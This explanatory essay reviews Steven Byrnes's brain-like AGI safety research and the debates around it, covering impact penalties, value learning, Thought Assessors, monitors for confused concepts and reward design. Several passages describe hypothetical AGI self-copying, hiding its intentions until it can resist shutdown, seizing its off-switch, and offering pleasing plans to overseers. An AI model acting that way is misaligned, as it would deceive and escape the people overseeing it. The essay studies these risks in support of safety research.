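Other proposals accept that the AGI's motives may be imperfect and try to limit the damage. Attainable utility preservation, an idea of the alignment researcher Alex Turner, penalises actions that greatly change what the agent could achieve. The designers invent a set of arbitrary goals, such as making it rain. They then ask how much each action a would change the agent's ability to achieve every one of them, compared with doing nothing (∅). In a common form, the agent's reward R becomes

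R′(s,a) = R(s,a) − (λ/N) Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s,a) − Qᵢ(s,∅)|

Here N is the number of invented goals, Qᵢ is how well the agent could do at goal i after taking the action in situation s, and λ sets the size of the penalty. Making more rain is an invented goal that nobody actually has, but an AGI that copied itself across the internet would be better able to achieve it, and almost any other goal, so the penalty would be large.

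Byrnes saw a way to build this into a brain-like AGI. The separate value functions he had proposed for tracing the AGI's motives could also track the invented goals. He then found two reasons why it wouldn't work.

One problem is that learning is useful for almost any goal. Suppose that copying itself would earn the AGI a reward of 3 and change its prospects on the invented goals by 5 on average, while reading a mathematics textbook would earn 1 and change them by 2. Each action's score is its reward minus λ times that change. With λ at 1, both actions score below zero, so the AGI prefers to do nothing. At 0.4, both score above zero, and copying scores higher. In this example, no value of λ allows the reading but prevents the copying. Defenders can hope that realistic numbers would separate the two, but Byrnes considers this kind of learning essential to the AGI he wants.

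His other objection is that an AGI with a model of itself knows it will never use its new power to make rain. Copying itself therefore doesn't change how much rain it expects, and the penalty disappears. A defender could answer that Qᵢ measures what the agent could achieve if it pursued goal i, whatever it actually intends. This fixes the definition, but the AGI still needs a way to estimate Qᵢ. The rain function doesn't guide its thinking, so it would probably never consider how its copies could change the weather. Byrnes expects estimates learned this way to be wildly inaccurate in a world far larger than the small grids researchers usually use to test such agents.

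The safest approach might be to leave out reinforcement learning altogether. A "tool AI" would learn only to predict its data and answer questions without pursuing goals. Byrnes was enamoured of this idea for a month or two a couple of years earlier. He gave it up because he no longer believed such a system could help much with AI alignment, or be capable enough that people would agree never to build anything stronger.

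Byrnes thought GPT-3 produced the kind of answers that jump to mind. Harder questions require a person to split up the problem, brainstorm, and give up on dead ends. Choosing among these moves resembles choosing moves in a video game, so he concluded that the AI would have to learn from rewards. He made the same objection to "microscope AI", in which people study what a predictive model has learned instead of using it as an agent. Someone had recently tried to persuade him to return to pure prediction, and he came away mostly confused. Developers have since used reinforcement learning to train language models to work through hard problems, which fits his argument.

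Designers might instead try to build an AGI that can't think about certain subjects. An AGI with no concept of itself would be less likely to plan for its own survival, and one that knew only science and engineering would struggle to manipulate people. Byrnes didn't know how to create such gaps reliably. He also suspected that removing self-awareness would remove the AGI's ability to monitor its own thinking, which it needs for hard problems. And he couldn't see how an AGI that knew nothing about people would help solve the alignment problem or make a solution unnecessary.

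Byrnes considered testing before release very important, because designers don't have to get something right the first time if they can test it safely. But an AGI that keeps learning will have thoughts and opportunities after release that it didn't have during testing. He had no further ideas about testing and didn't know what the common advice to do "adversarial testing" would mean in practice. Developers who release fixed models and replace them regularly are better off because they can test the exact version people will use, but they still can't test it in every situation it will encounter.

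### Learning what people want

In value learning, the AI is meant to work out people's goals and adopt them. The best-known form is inverse reinforcement learning, in which the AI observes behaviour and infers the rewards that would explain it. Byrnes got little out of the papers on this subject because he didn't see how to point to "what the human is trying to do" in a world-model learned from scratch. He thought that if designers could do that, the rest of the problem would need little further work.

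A reader of the April post proposed that the AI should model human behaviour, sort its causes into values, knowledge and everything else, and then keep the values while improving the knowledge. Byrnes got stuck at the first step, because an AI that has learned from YouTube has a model of people, bouncing balls and digging trucks, and someone has to find the part of that model that represents people doing things on purpose.

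Another reader suggested combining hand-written parts with learned ones, as makers of industrial robots do. Byrnes replied that the AGI would keep forming its own concepts and might not use the supplied ones as intended. It might apply a hand-written model of humans to teddy bears and weigh their welfare against people's. Or it might build a second model of people from scratch and ignore the original, which its concern for people depended on. The reader answered that Byrnes had misunderstood the proposal, which changes a few very large parts of the AI's model without decoding what the AI has learned inside them.

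Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of alignment, suggested a way to avoid having to search for human actions. Byrnes had used her 2018 research agenda as an example of work that seemed to require a ready-made model of a human. She replied in the comments on his August update that human actions could enter the system through a fixed channel, such as a person's Facebook posts. Byrnes realised he had been picturing a robot that watches someone soak lentils and has only unlabelled patterns from which to work out what the person is doing. If the person types at a keyboard instead, the AI can treat every keystroke as a deliberate action and learn to predict the next one.

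Someone could hijack the channel, so Kosoy suggested "quantilizing" the imitation. The AI considers what the person might plausibly do, ranks the possibilities by how well it expects them to turn out, and picks at random from, say, the best 1%. This makes any action at most a hundred times more likely than it was for the person. If she had a one-in-a-million chance of doing something disastrous, the AI's chance is at most one in ten thousand. The AI could rank the possibilities using a second channel, through which the person reports how things are going.

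Byrnes called this a nice end-to-end story but feared such an AI would stop improving long before unsafe AGIs did. For instance, to find a new way of thinking about alignment, it would have to explore thoughts it had never seen a person have. Kosoy answered that it could choose anything it confidently predicted a person could do, including things it had never seen anyone do. Kosoy added that it would only need to be more capable than people, since it would then find solutions at least as good as theirs.

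The dispute then turned to how the AI becomes so good at predicting. Byrnes imagined a world in which nobody had invented the concept of entropy, so the AI couldn't learn it from people. He thought the AI would have to search for such concepts deliberately, by planning and examining its own thinking, and that an AI able to do this might also think of seizing its off-switch. The designers would then have to control that search, which is the problem they started with. Alternatively, the AI could imitate how people form new ideas as well as what they type. But keystrokes reveal little about how people form ideas, and Byrnes thought this approach would work best if the AI ran human-like algorithms, which brought him back to his own version of imitation.

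Kosoy hoped to prove that a learning algorithm performs well by a standard that includes safety. This wouldn't require anticipating every concept the AI might discover, just as programming AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, didn't require anticipating its strategies. She took the success of brains and deep learning as evidence that powerful algorithms with provable guarantees exist. Byrnes replied that nobody has such a guarantee for either the brain or AlphaGo. He expected that any proof for a human-level learner would first have to show that the learner was aligned, which would make the performance guarantee redundant. Kosoy found this circular because she didn't see what "aligned" could mean here other than having a guarantee about performance.

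The theory she was hoping for is still missing for today's systems. The British government's AI Security Institute lists as an open research problem the lack of a concise theory that predicts how small training updates produce a model's large-scale behaviour. Such a theory may exist, but designers can't use it to certify a brain-like AGI until someone finds it.

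## From the post to the 2022 series and the work since

Byrnes now refers readers of the 2021 post to *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety*, a series of fifteen posts that he published between January and May 2022 and has revised several times since. The neuroscientist Adam Marblestone and others criticised drafts before publication. In the 2021 post Byrnes mostly asked readers to assume his kind of agent, but in the series he spends six posts arguing that the human brain is such an agent before turning to safety.

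Byrnes divides the brain into two parts. The Learning Subsystem, which includes the cortex, starts out knowing nothing and builds its world-model during a person's lifetime. The Steering Subsystem consists of the hypothalamus and brainstem. Its genetically specified circuits supply the reward function, under which pain is bad and eating when hungry is good. Byrnes holds that every human desire, even the desire for justice, comes directly or indirectly from these circuits. In *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, he points out that researchers have found small groups of cells in the rodent hypothalamus that control parenting, sociability and aggression. He adds that if programmers fixed MuZero's reward at zero, it would make random moves forever and never start fighting for justice.

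Thought Assessors connect the two subsystems. Each is a learned component that scores the current thought on one dimension, such as whether it calls for cringing or salivating, and passes the score to the Steering Subsystem. When a score turns out to be wrong, the Steering Subsystem sends back a correction. The programmers of a brain-like AGI would write its Steering Subsystem and choose its Thought Assessors.

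| In the 2021 post | In the series | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Agent in four parts | Posts 2–9 | Byrnes argues for it from neuroscience |
| Value function | Posts 5 and 6 | Many Thought Assessors, one for each dimension |
| Outer and inner gaps | Post 10 | A 2026 addition on why debugging will stop working |
| Tool AI and limits on the AGI | Post 11 | A general argument that no trick avoids the alignment problem |
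| Helpful, cautious AGI | Posts 12 and 14 | Now "controlled AGI", with any motive the designers choose |
| First-person problem | Post 14 | Still unsolved |
| Conservatism | Post 14 | A detector of doubtful cases can trigger it |
| Reading the AGI's motives | Posts 9 and 14 | Thousands of extra Thought Assessors for inspection |
| Human-like social instincts | Posts 12 and 13 | First sketches of how the circuits might work |

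In the addition on debugging, Byrnes answers the obvious objection that people train agents by reinforcement learning all the time without disaster. When an agent does something unwanted, its developers turn it off, change the reward or the training environment, and try again. Byrnes expects this to keep working, with ever more impressive and profitable results, until an agent can plan well enough to treat being turned off as one more obstacle. It would then hide its intentions until its developers could no longer stop it. If he is right, a long run of successful debugging is weak evidence about what happens after that point.

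### Two paths and what would justify each

"Controlled AGI" covers more than the helpful AGI of the 2021 post. The designers might want an AGI that does whatever its supervisor asks, or one that improves solar cells without causing a disaster. Byrnes leaves that choice open and asks only how they could install the motive they chose. With a "social-instinct AGI", they would know its goals in less detail, but would trust it because they understood the drives that produced those goals.

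Byrnes recommends working on both controlled AGI and AGI with social instincts. Designers could also combine the two, for example by giving a controlled AGI some social instincts as a safeguard against wildly unexpected behaviour. Nobody knows whether either approach is feasible, and there is no example of a controlled AGI in nature. He is more hopeful about social instincts because people sometimes behave altruistically.

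The human example is not fully reassuring, because the AGI won't resemble a human in every respect, so designers can't learn what to expect just by looking at people. Byrnes thinks a realistic hope is to understand the 20% of the circuitry that produces 80% of human social behaviour. The AGI will also have had a very different life. Designers would therefore need a detailed theory of how instincts and experience combine to form moral intuitions, which he compares to a whole textbook that nobody has written.

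Some people suggest raising the AGI in a loving family. Byrnes replies that people have tried this with wolves and chimpanzees, and that someone often lost a limb. An upbringing can only work on dispositions that are already there. He thinks a loving family would probably work if the designers had installed the right instincts, but it might be too slow. An AGI that ran a thousand times faster than a brain could go through twenty years of experience in about a week. If it also needed 5,000 hours of live conversation, the conversations alone would take thirty weeks, unless many copies talked to different people at once and pooled what they learned. A competitor who skipped them would finish much sooner. Byrnes would rather have the AGI learn mostly from videos, perhaps with labels showing which characters to admire.

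In January 2026 he added that designers control only the AGI's childhood. It keeps learning after release, so it may lose what it learned in training, just as grown children who move to a distant city may drop habits their parents taught them. He therefore expects its innate drives to matter more than its early training in the long run, though early training could still determine what it does before then, including irreversible actions.

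### How an instinct could respond to a learned concept

In *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 13. Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, Byrnes asks how inborn social drives can respond to learned concepts, which any theory of social instincts has to explain. Suppose Rita makes a remark about politics that implies she thinks you are stupid. It stings, and Byrnes attributes the sting to an inborn drive to feel liked and admired. But the genes can't have connected that drive to your concept of Rita, because you acquired the concept during your life. A programmer faces the same obstacle when trying to reward honesty in an AI whose world-model has no labels.

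Imprinting in geese may be an example of a way around it. Between about 13 and 16 hours after hatching, a gosling fixes on something conspicuous, usually its mother but sometimes an object such as a boot, and follows it from then on. Byrnes proposes that a crude detector in the brainstem reacts to anything roughly mother-like and trains a Thought Assessor to give a high score to whatever the gosling is seeing. The training stops permanently when this period ends, leaving a Thought Assessor that recognises one particular goose. Because the genes specify where its output goes, innate circuits can use it to reward the gosling for staying close. Byrnes finds this plausible but hasn't read enough of the research to know whether it is correct.

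Human instincts also have to respond to what other people feel. Byrnes suggests that the world-model represents "his stomach is getting punched" with some of the same patterns as "my stomach is getting punched", so seeing another man punched would produce a faint signal to cringe. He calls this a transient empathetic simulation. It gives the Steering Subsystem evidence of another person's feelings in a form its innate circuits can use. A simple envy circuit might issue a negative reward whenever a person is unhappy and receives a signal that someone else is happy. Other circuits could produce guilt or compassion from similar signals, so the mechanism does not favour kindness.

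Part of his evidence is introspective. When a friend admires something he has done, he feels proudest at the moment he imagines the friend's admiration. He also can't think of another way to build most social instincts, given the rest of his model. That argument depends on the model, and Byrnes admits that a critic could conclude instead that the cortex doesn't learn from scratch. He expects evolutionary psychologists such as Steven Pinker to reject learning from scratch, because they think evolution built specialised mechanisms into the cortex. The neuroscientist Randall O'Reilly sides with Byrnes. If the critics are right, the genes may specify some social concepts directly, and an AGI that learned everything from scratch would resemble the brain less.

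### Installing and checking a chosen motive

Byrnes says he holds his opinions on controlled AGI less firmly than any others in the series. He would give such an AGI Thought Assessors for safety, which score a plan on whether it involves the AGI being helpful or deceiving anyone. He might add one for the task, which could score whether the plan will lead to a better solar panel. He would also add about 30,000 for inspection, one for every word in the dictionary. Their scores would go only to the programmers, as a rough indication of what the AGI was thinking about. He hopes all of these would add only 1% to the cost of running the AGI, but he doesn't know.

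The programmers would train the Thought Assessors on labelled videos and then freeze them before release. This doesn't solve the first-person problem, and freezing creates another. As the AGI learns, its world-model changes, so a frozen Thought Assessor may come to respond to something quite different. If the programmers keep training it instead, somebody has to keep supplying correct labels, even for situations nobody has thought about, such as what "human flourishing" would mean for people who had merged with computers, or for superintelligent octopuses. Stuart Armstrong, an alignment researcher, calls extending such concepts "concept extrapolation", and he was more optimistic about it than Byrnes.

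A simple monitoring program might at least notice when the AGI's concepts are breaking down. Byrnes lists four possible signs:

- A Thought Assessor gives a wide range of possible scores, which indicates uncertainty.
- Thought Assessors diverge in ways they haven't before.
- The AGI's estimate of a plan keeps switching between better and worse than expected as it considers different aspects, much as a person feels torn.
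- The world-model settles on an interpretation that it had considered very improbable, which suggests confusion.

He is cautiously optimistic about this because the program wouldn't need to know what the AGI was thinking about. But the program would miss errors the AGI makes confidently. For instance, the trip assistant might approve its invented funeral without any sign of doubt.

Byrnes has no good answer to what should happen once the program finds a doubtful case. It could reject the plan, as in conservatism, though programmers might again turn the caution down too far. It could also shut the AGI down and print out its internal activity, so the programmers could work out what it was considering and assign a value by hand. He calls this example slightly silly because the programmers probably won't have good enough tools to understand the printout. Or the AGI might ask for guidance itself,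 if its wish to do so held up in new situations. He leaves room for other options but doesn't name any.

Ideally, the programmers would prove that the AGI wanted to be helpful. Byrnes thinks they most likely can't, but he considers two strategies. One is to define the objects in the world precisely, translate the AGI's concepts into those terms, and prove theorems about what it is trying to do. He associates this strategy with the alignment researcher John Wentworth and doubts that anyone could describe honesty, or even daytime, in terms of objects in three-dimensional space.

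Wentworth replied in the comments that his objects don't need a location. On his view, a concept is natural when the same information turns up in many places. For example, if it is light outside your house, it is probably light outside your office too, and "daytime" is what the two observations have in common. He added that if corrigibility turned out to be a natural concept, researchers might not need to define most other concepts. His reply answers the objection about daytime, but Byrnes still doubted that a definition would work in every future the AGI might consider creating, especially for a concept like corrigibility.

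The other strategy is to match parts of the AGI's world-model to a model that people can read, such as Cyc, a large database of hand-written common-sense knowledge. The match would be fuzzy and have many gaps. Byrnes has a faint hope for this strategy because programs can learn to translate between two languages without seeing any translated sentences, apparently by matching the languages' structures. A fuzzy match might help programmers inspect an AGI, but it is hard to see how it could support a proof.

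Byrnes ends the discussion "pretty stumped" and mildly pessimistic about finding a good solution. He finds social-instinct AGI "somewhat less doomed", so he has put much of his effort there.

### Following both paths after 2022

In 2023 Byrnes wrote a short plan for what he calls "mediocre alignment", which combines the most obvious ideas for a controlled AGI. The programmers would use labelled examples to train the AGI to recognise plans that lead to human flourishing, then make it want flourishing above everything else. Byrnes is fairly optimistic that they could do this, but has little idea what would happen next. The AGI might stop human society from ever changing, because change would make the world a worse match for its concept of flourishing. It might replace people with a simulation that matched the concept better, or it might bring about a wonderful future. Byrnes is mildly sceptical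 of the plan but goes back and forth. He thinks a plan with stakes this high should start with a strong reason to expect success, which this one lacks.

He made more progress on social instincts, and reported a great deal of it in the 2024 edition of his annual review, *My AGI safety research*. Late that year he published a sketch of the neuroscience, which gave him hypotheses about how drives such as compassion and norm-following might work. He still wants much more experimental data, especially maps of the connections between neurons, to test what he calls armchair hypothesising.

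In 2025 he tried to apply these ideas to AGI and found this much slower and harder than his 2024 work, as he wrote in the next edition of *My AGI safety research*. By the January 2026 revision of the series, he thought that the circuits behind compassion and schadenfreude were separate, so designers could strengthen one and weaken the other. That supports a hope he had held since 2021. But he expected side effects, and other kind and cruel instincts might be impossible to separate. Competition could also push companies to replace generous AGIs with selfish ones.

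*We need a field of Reward Function Design*, his 2025 appeal to other researchers, connects this work to AI engineering. He says a 300-page textbook on reinforcement learning typically has a few paragraphs on what the reward should be, and the rest is about how to maximise it. Yet a tiny change in the reward can transform the result. If programmers reverse the reward for winning a board game, the same program becomes very good at losing. Byrnes hopes that explaining how the brain's rewards lead to compassion will suggest better rewards for AGI. In 2026 he added reward function design to the series' recommended research programmes, rating it four stars out of five, or five for work aimed narrowly at alignment. He published long notes on human-like social drives that July.

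In 2026, a reader suggested to Byrnes that the choice of goals might matter less if the AGI disliked risk, an idea proposed by the philosophers William MacAskill and Elliott Thornley. An AI that prefers a small, certain payment to a gamble on a vast one should prefer working for people to attempting a takeover that might fail. Byrnes asked what would happen if a company wanted such an AI to stop somebody else's rogue AI. If people checked its plan, they might reject a good one, so the AI would do better to offer a plan that pleased them. If they didn't check, it could take what it wanted without any risk. The reader agreed that this was a flaw, but thought that an AI with people's full trust could probably contain the others. Byrnes answered that people would then be at the mercy of the AI they had trusted. Byrnes's dilemma seems strongest for problems like this one, where people learn whether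 the advice was good only when it is too late to withhold payment.

### Whether language models change the picture

Both paths are meant for an AGI that nobody has built. In the review of 4 December 2026, the latest edition of *My AGI safety research*, Byrnes keeps the threat model he has had since 2019. He thinks human intelligence comes mainly from a fairly uniform learning algorithm, centred on the cortex, that is different from language models and more powerful. Nobody knows how it works, but he expects someone to reverse-engineer it or reinvent something similar. In January he estimated that superintelligent brain-like AGI was 5 to 25 years away, but added that it might come sooner or later.

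To test what language models lack, Byrnes asks whether one could write a business plan, found a company and build it over several years to a billion dollars in annual revenue, with no human help. In January 2026 he said they fell comically short. He blames their reliance on imitation, which he thinks prevents them from working things out far beyond what people already know, as human societies have done. By July 2026 developers were also training the models extensively on reward, but Byrnes argued in a post that month that imitation still supplied most of their power.

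In 2026, language models proved famous conjectures that mathematicians had failed to settle for decades, which is hard to reconcile with a strong version of that claim. The results are weaker evidence about the company test, because a computer can check a proof within hours or days, which gives both training and search unusually good feedback, while a founder may wait years to learn whether a decision was right. Byrnes may still be right that language models can't keep learning from experience as people do, but he has less reason to say that they can't go beyond human knowledge.

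Byrnes's comparison of human and AI driving is also weaker than it looks. He contrasts a person who learns to drive in about a week with the 15 years and billions of dollars that experts spent teaching AIs to do it. Commenters replied that a new driver has already spent years learning how the physical world works, and that engineers have spent a century designing roads and cars for people. Those advantages would explain much of the difference, even if the brain's learning algorithm were not especially powerful.

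If language models reach AGI first, developers will still have to decide what to reward. One commenter argued that imitation gives a language model a range of possible behaviours, and that training on reward then selects among them and accounts for most of the model's alignment. But the commenter saw little research on how different rewards would change the result. *My research agenda and work* treats language models with added systems for continuous learning and planning as the most likely route to an AI that could take control, but allows that Byrnes's kind of AGI could overtake them. These extended language models would start with a grasp of human concepts and instructions, which Byrnes's agent has to acquire from scratch. But as they kept learning from experience, their developers would face the problem of changing values that Byrnes described in 2021.

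The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who wrote the essay comparing alien motives to the odd mistakes of image classifiers, later gave a talk on how human an AGI's motives would have to be. He had joined Anthropic since writing the essay, but spoke for himself. In *Video and transcript of talk on human-like-ness in AI safety*, Carlsmith (2025) argues that strange motives can be reliable enough. If so, designers could make a controlled AGI safe without reproducing human instincts.

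His comparison fits Byrnes's Thought Assessors well, because they too are classifiers trained on labelled examples. But the pictures an image classifier receives usually weren't chosen to fool it, whereas an AGI searching for high-scoring plans tends to find ones that its Thought Assessors misjudge. A classifier's accuracy on ordinary new images is therefore weak evidence that a Thought Assessor would be safe. Designers would need to know how a Thought Assessor performs on the plans that a capable AGI would choose.
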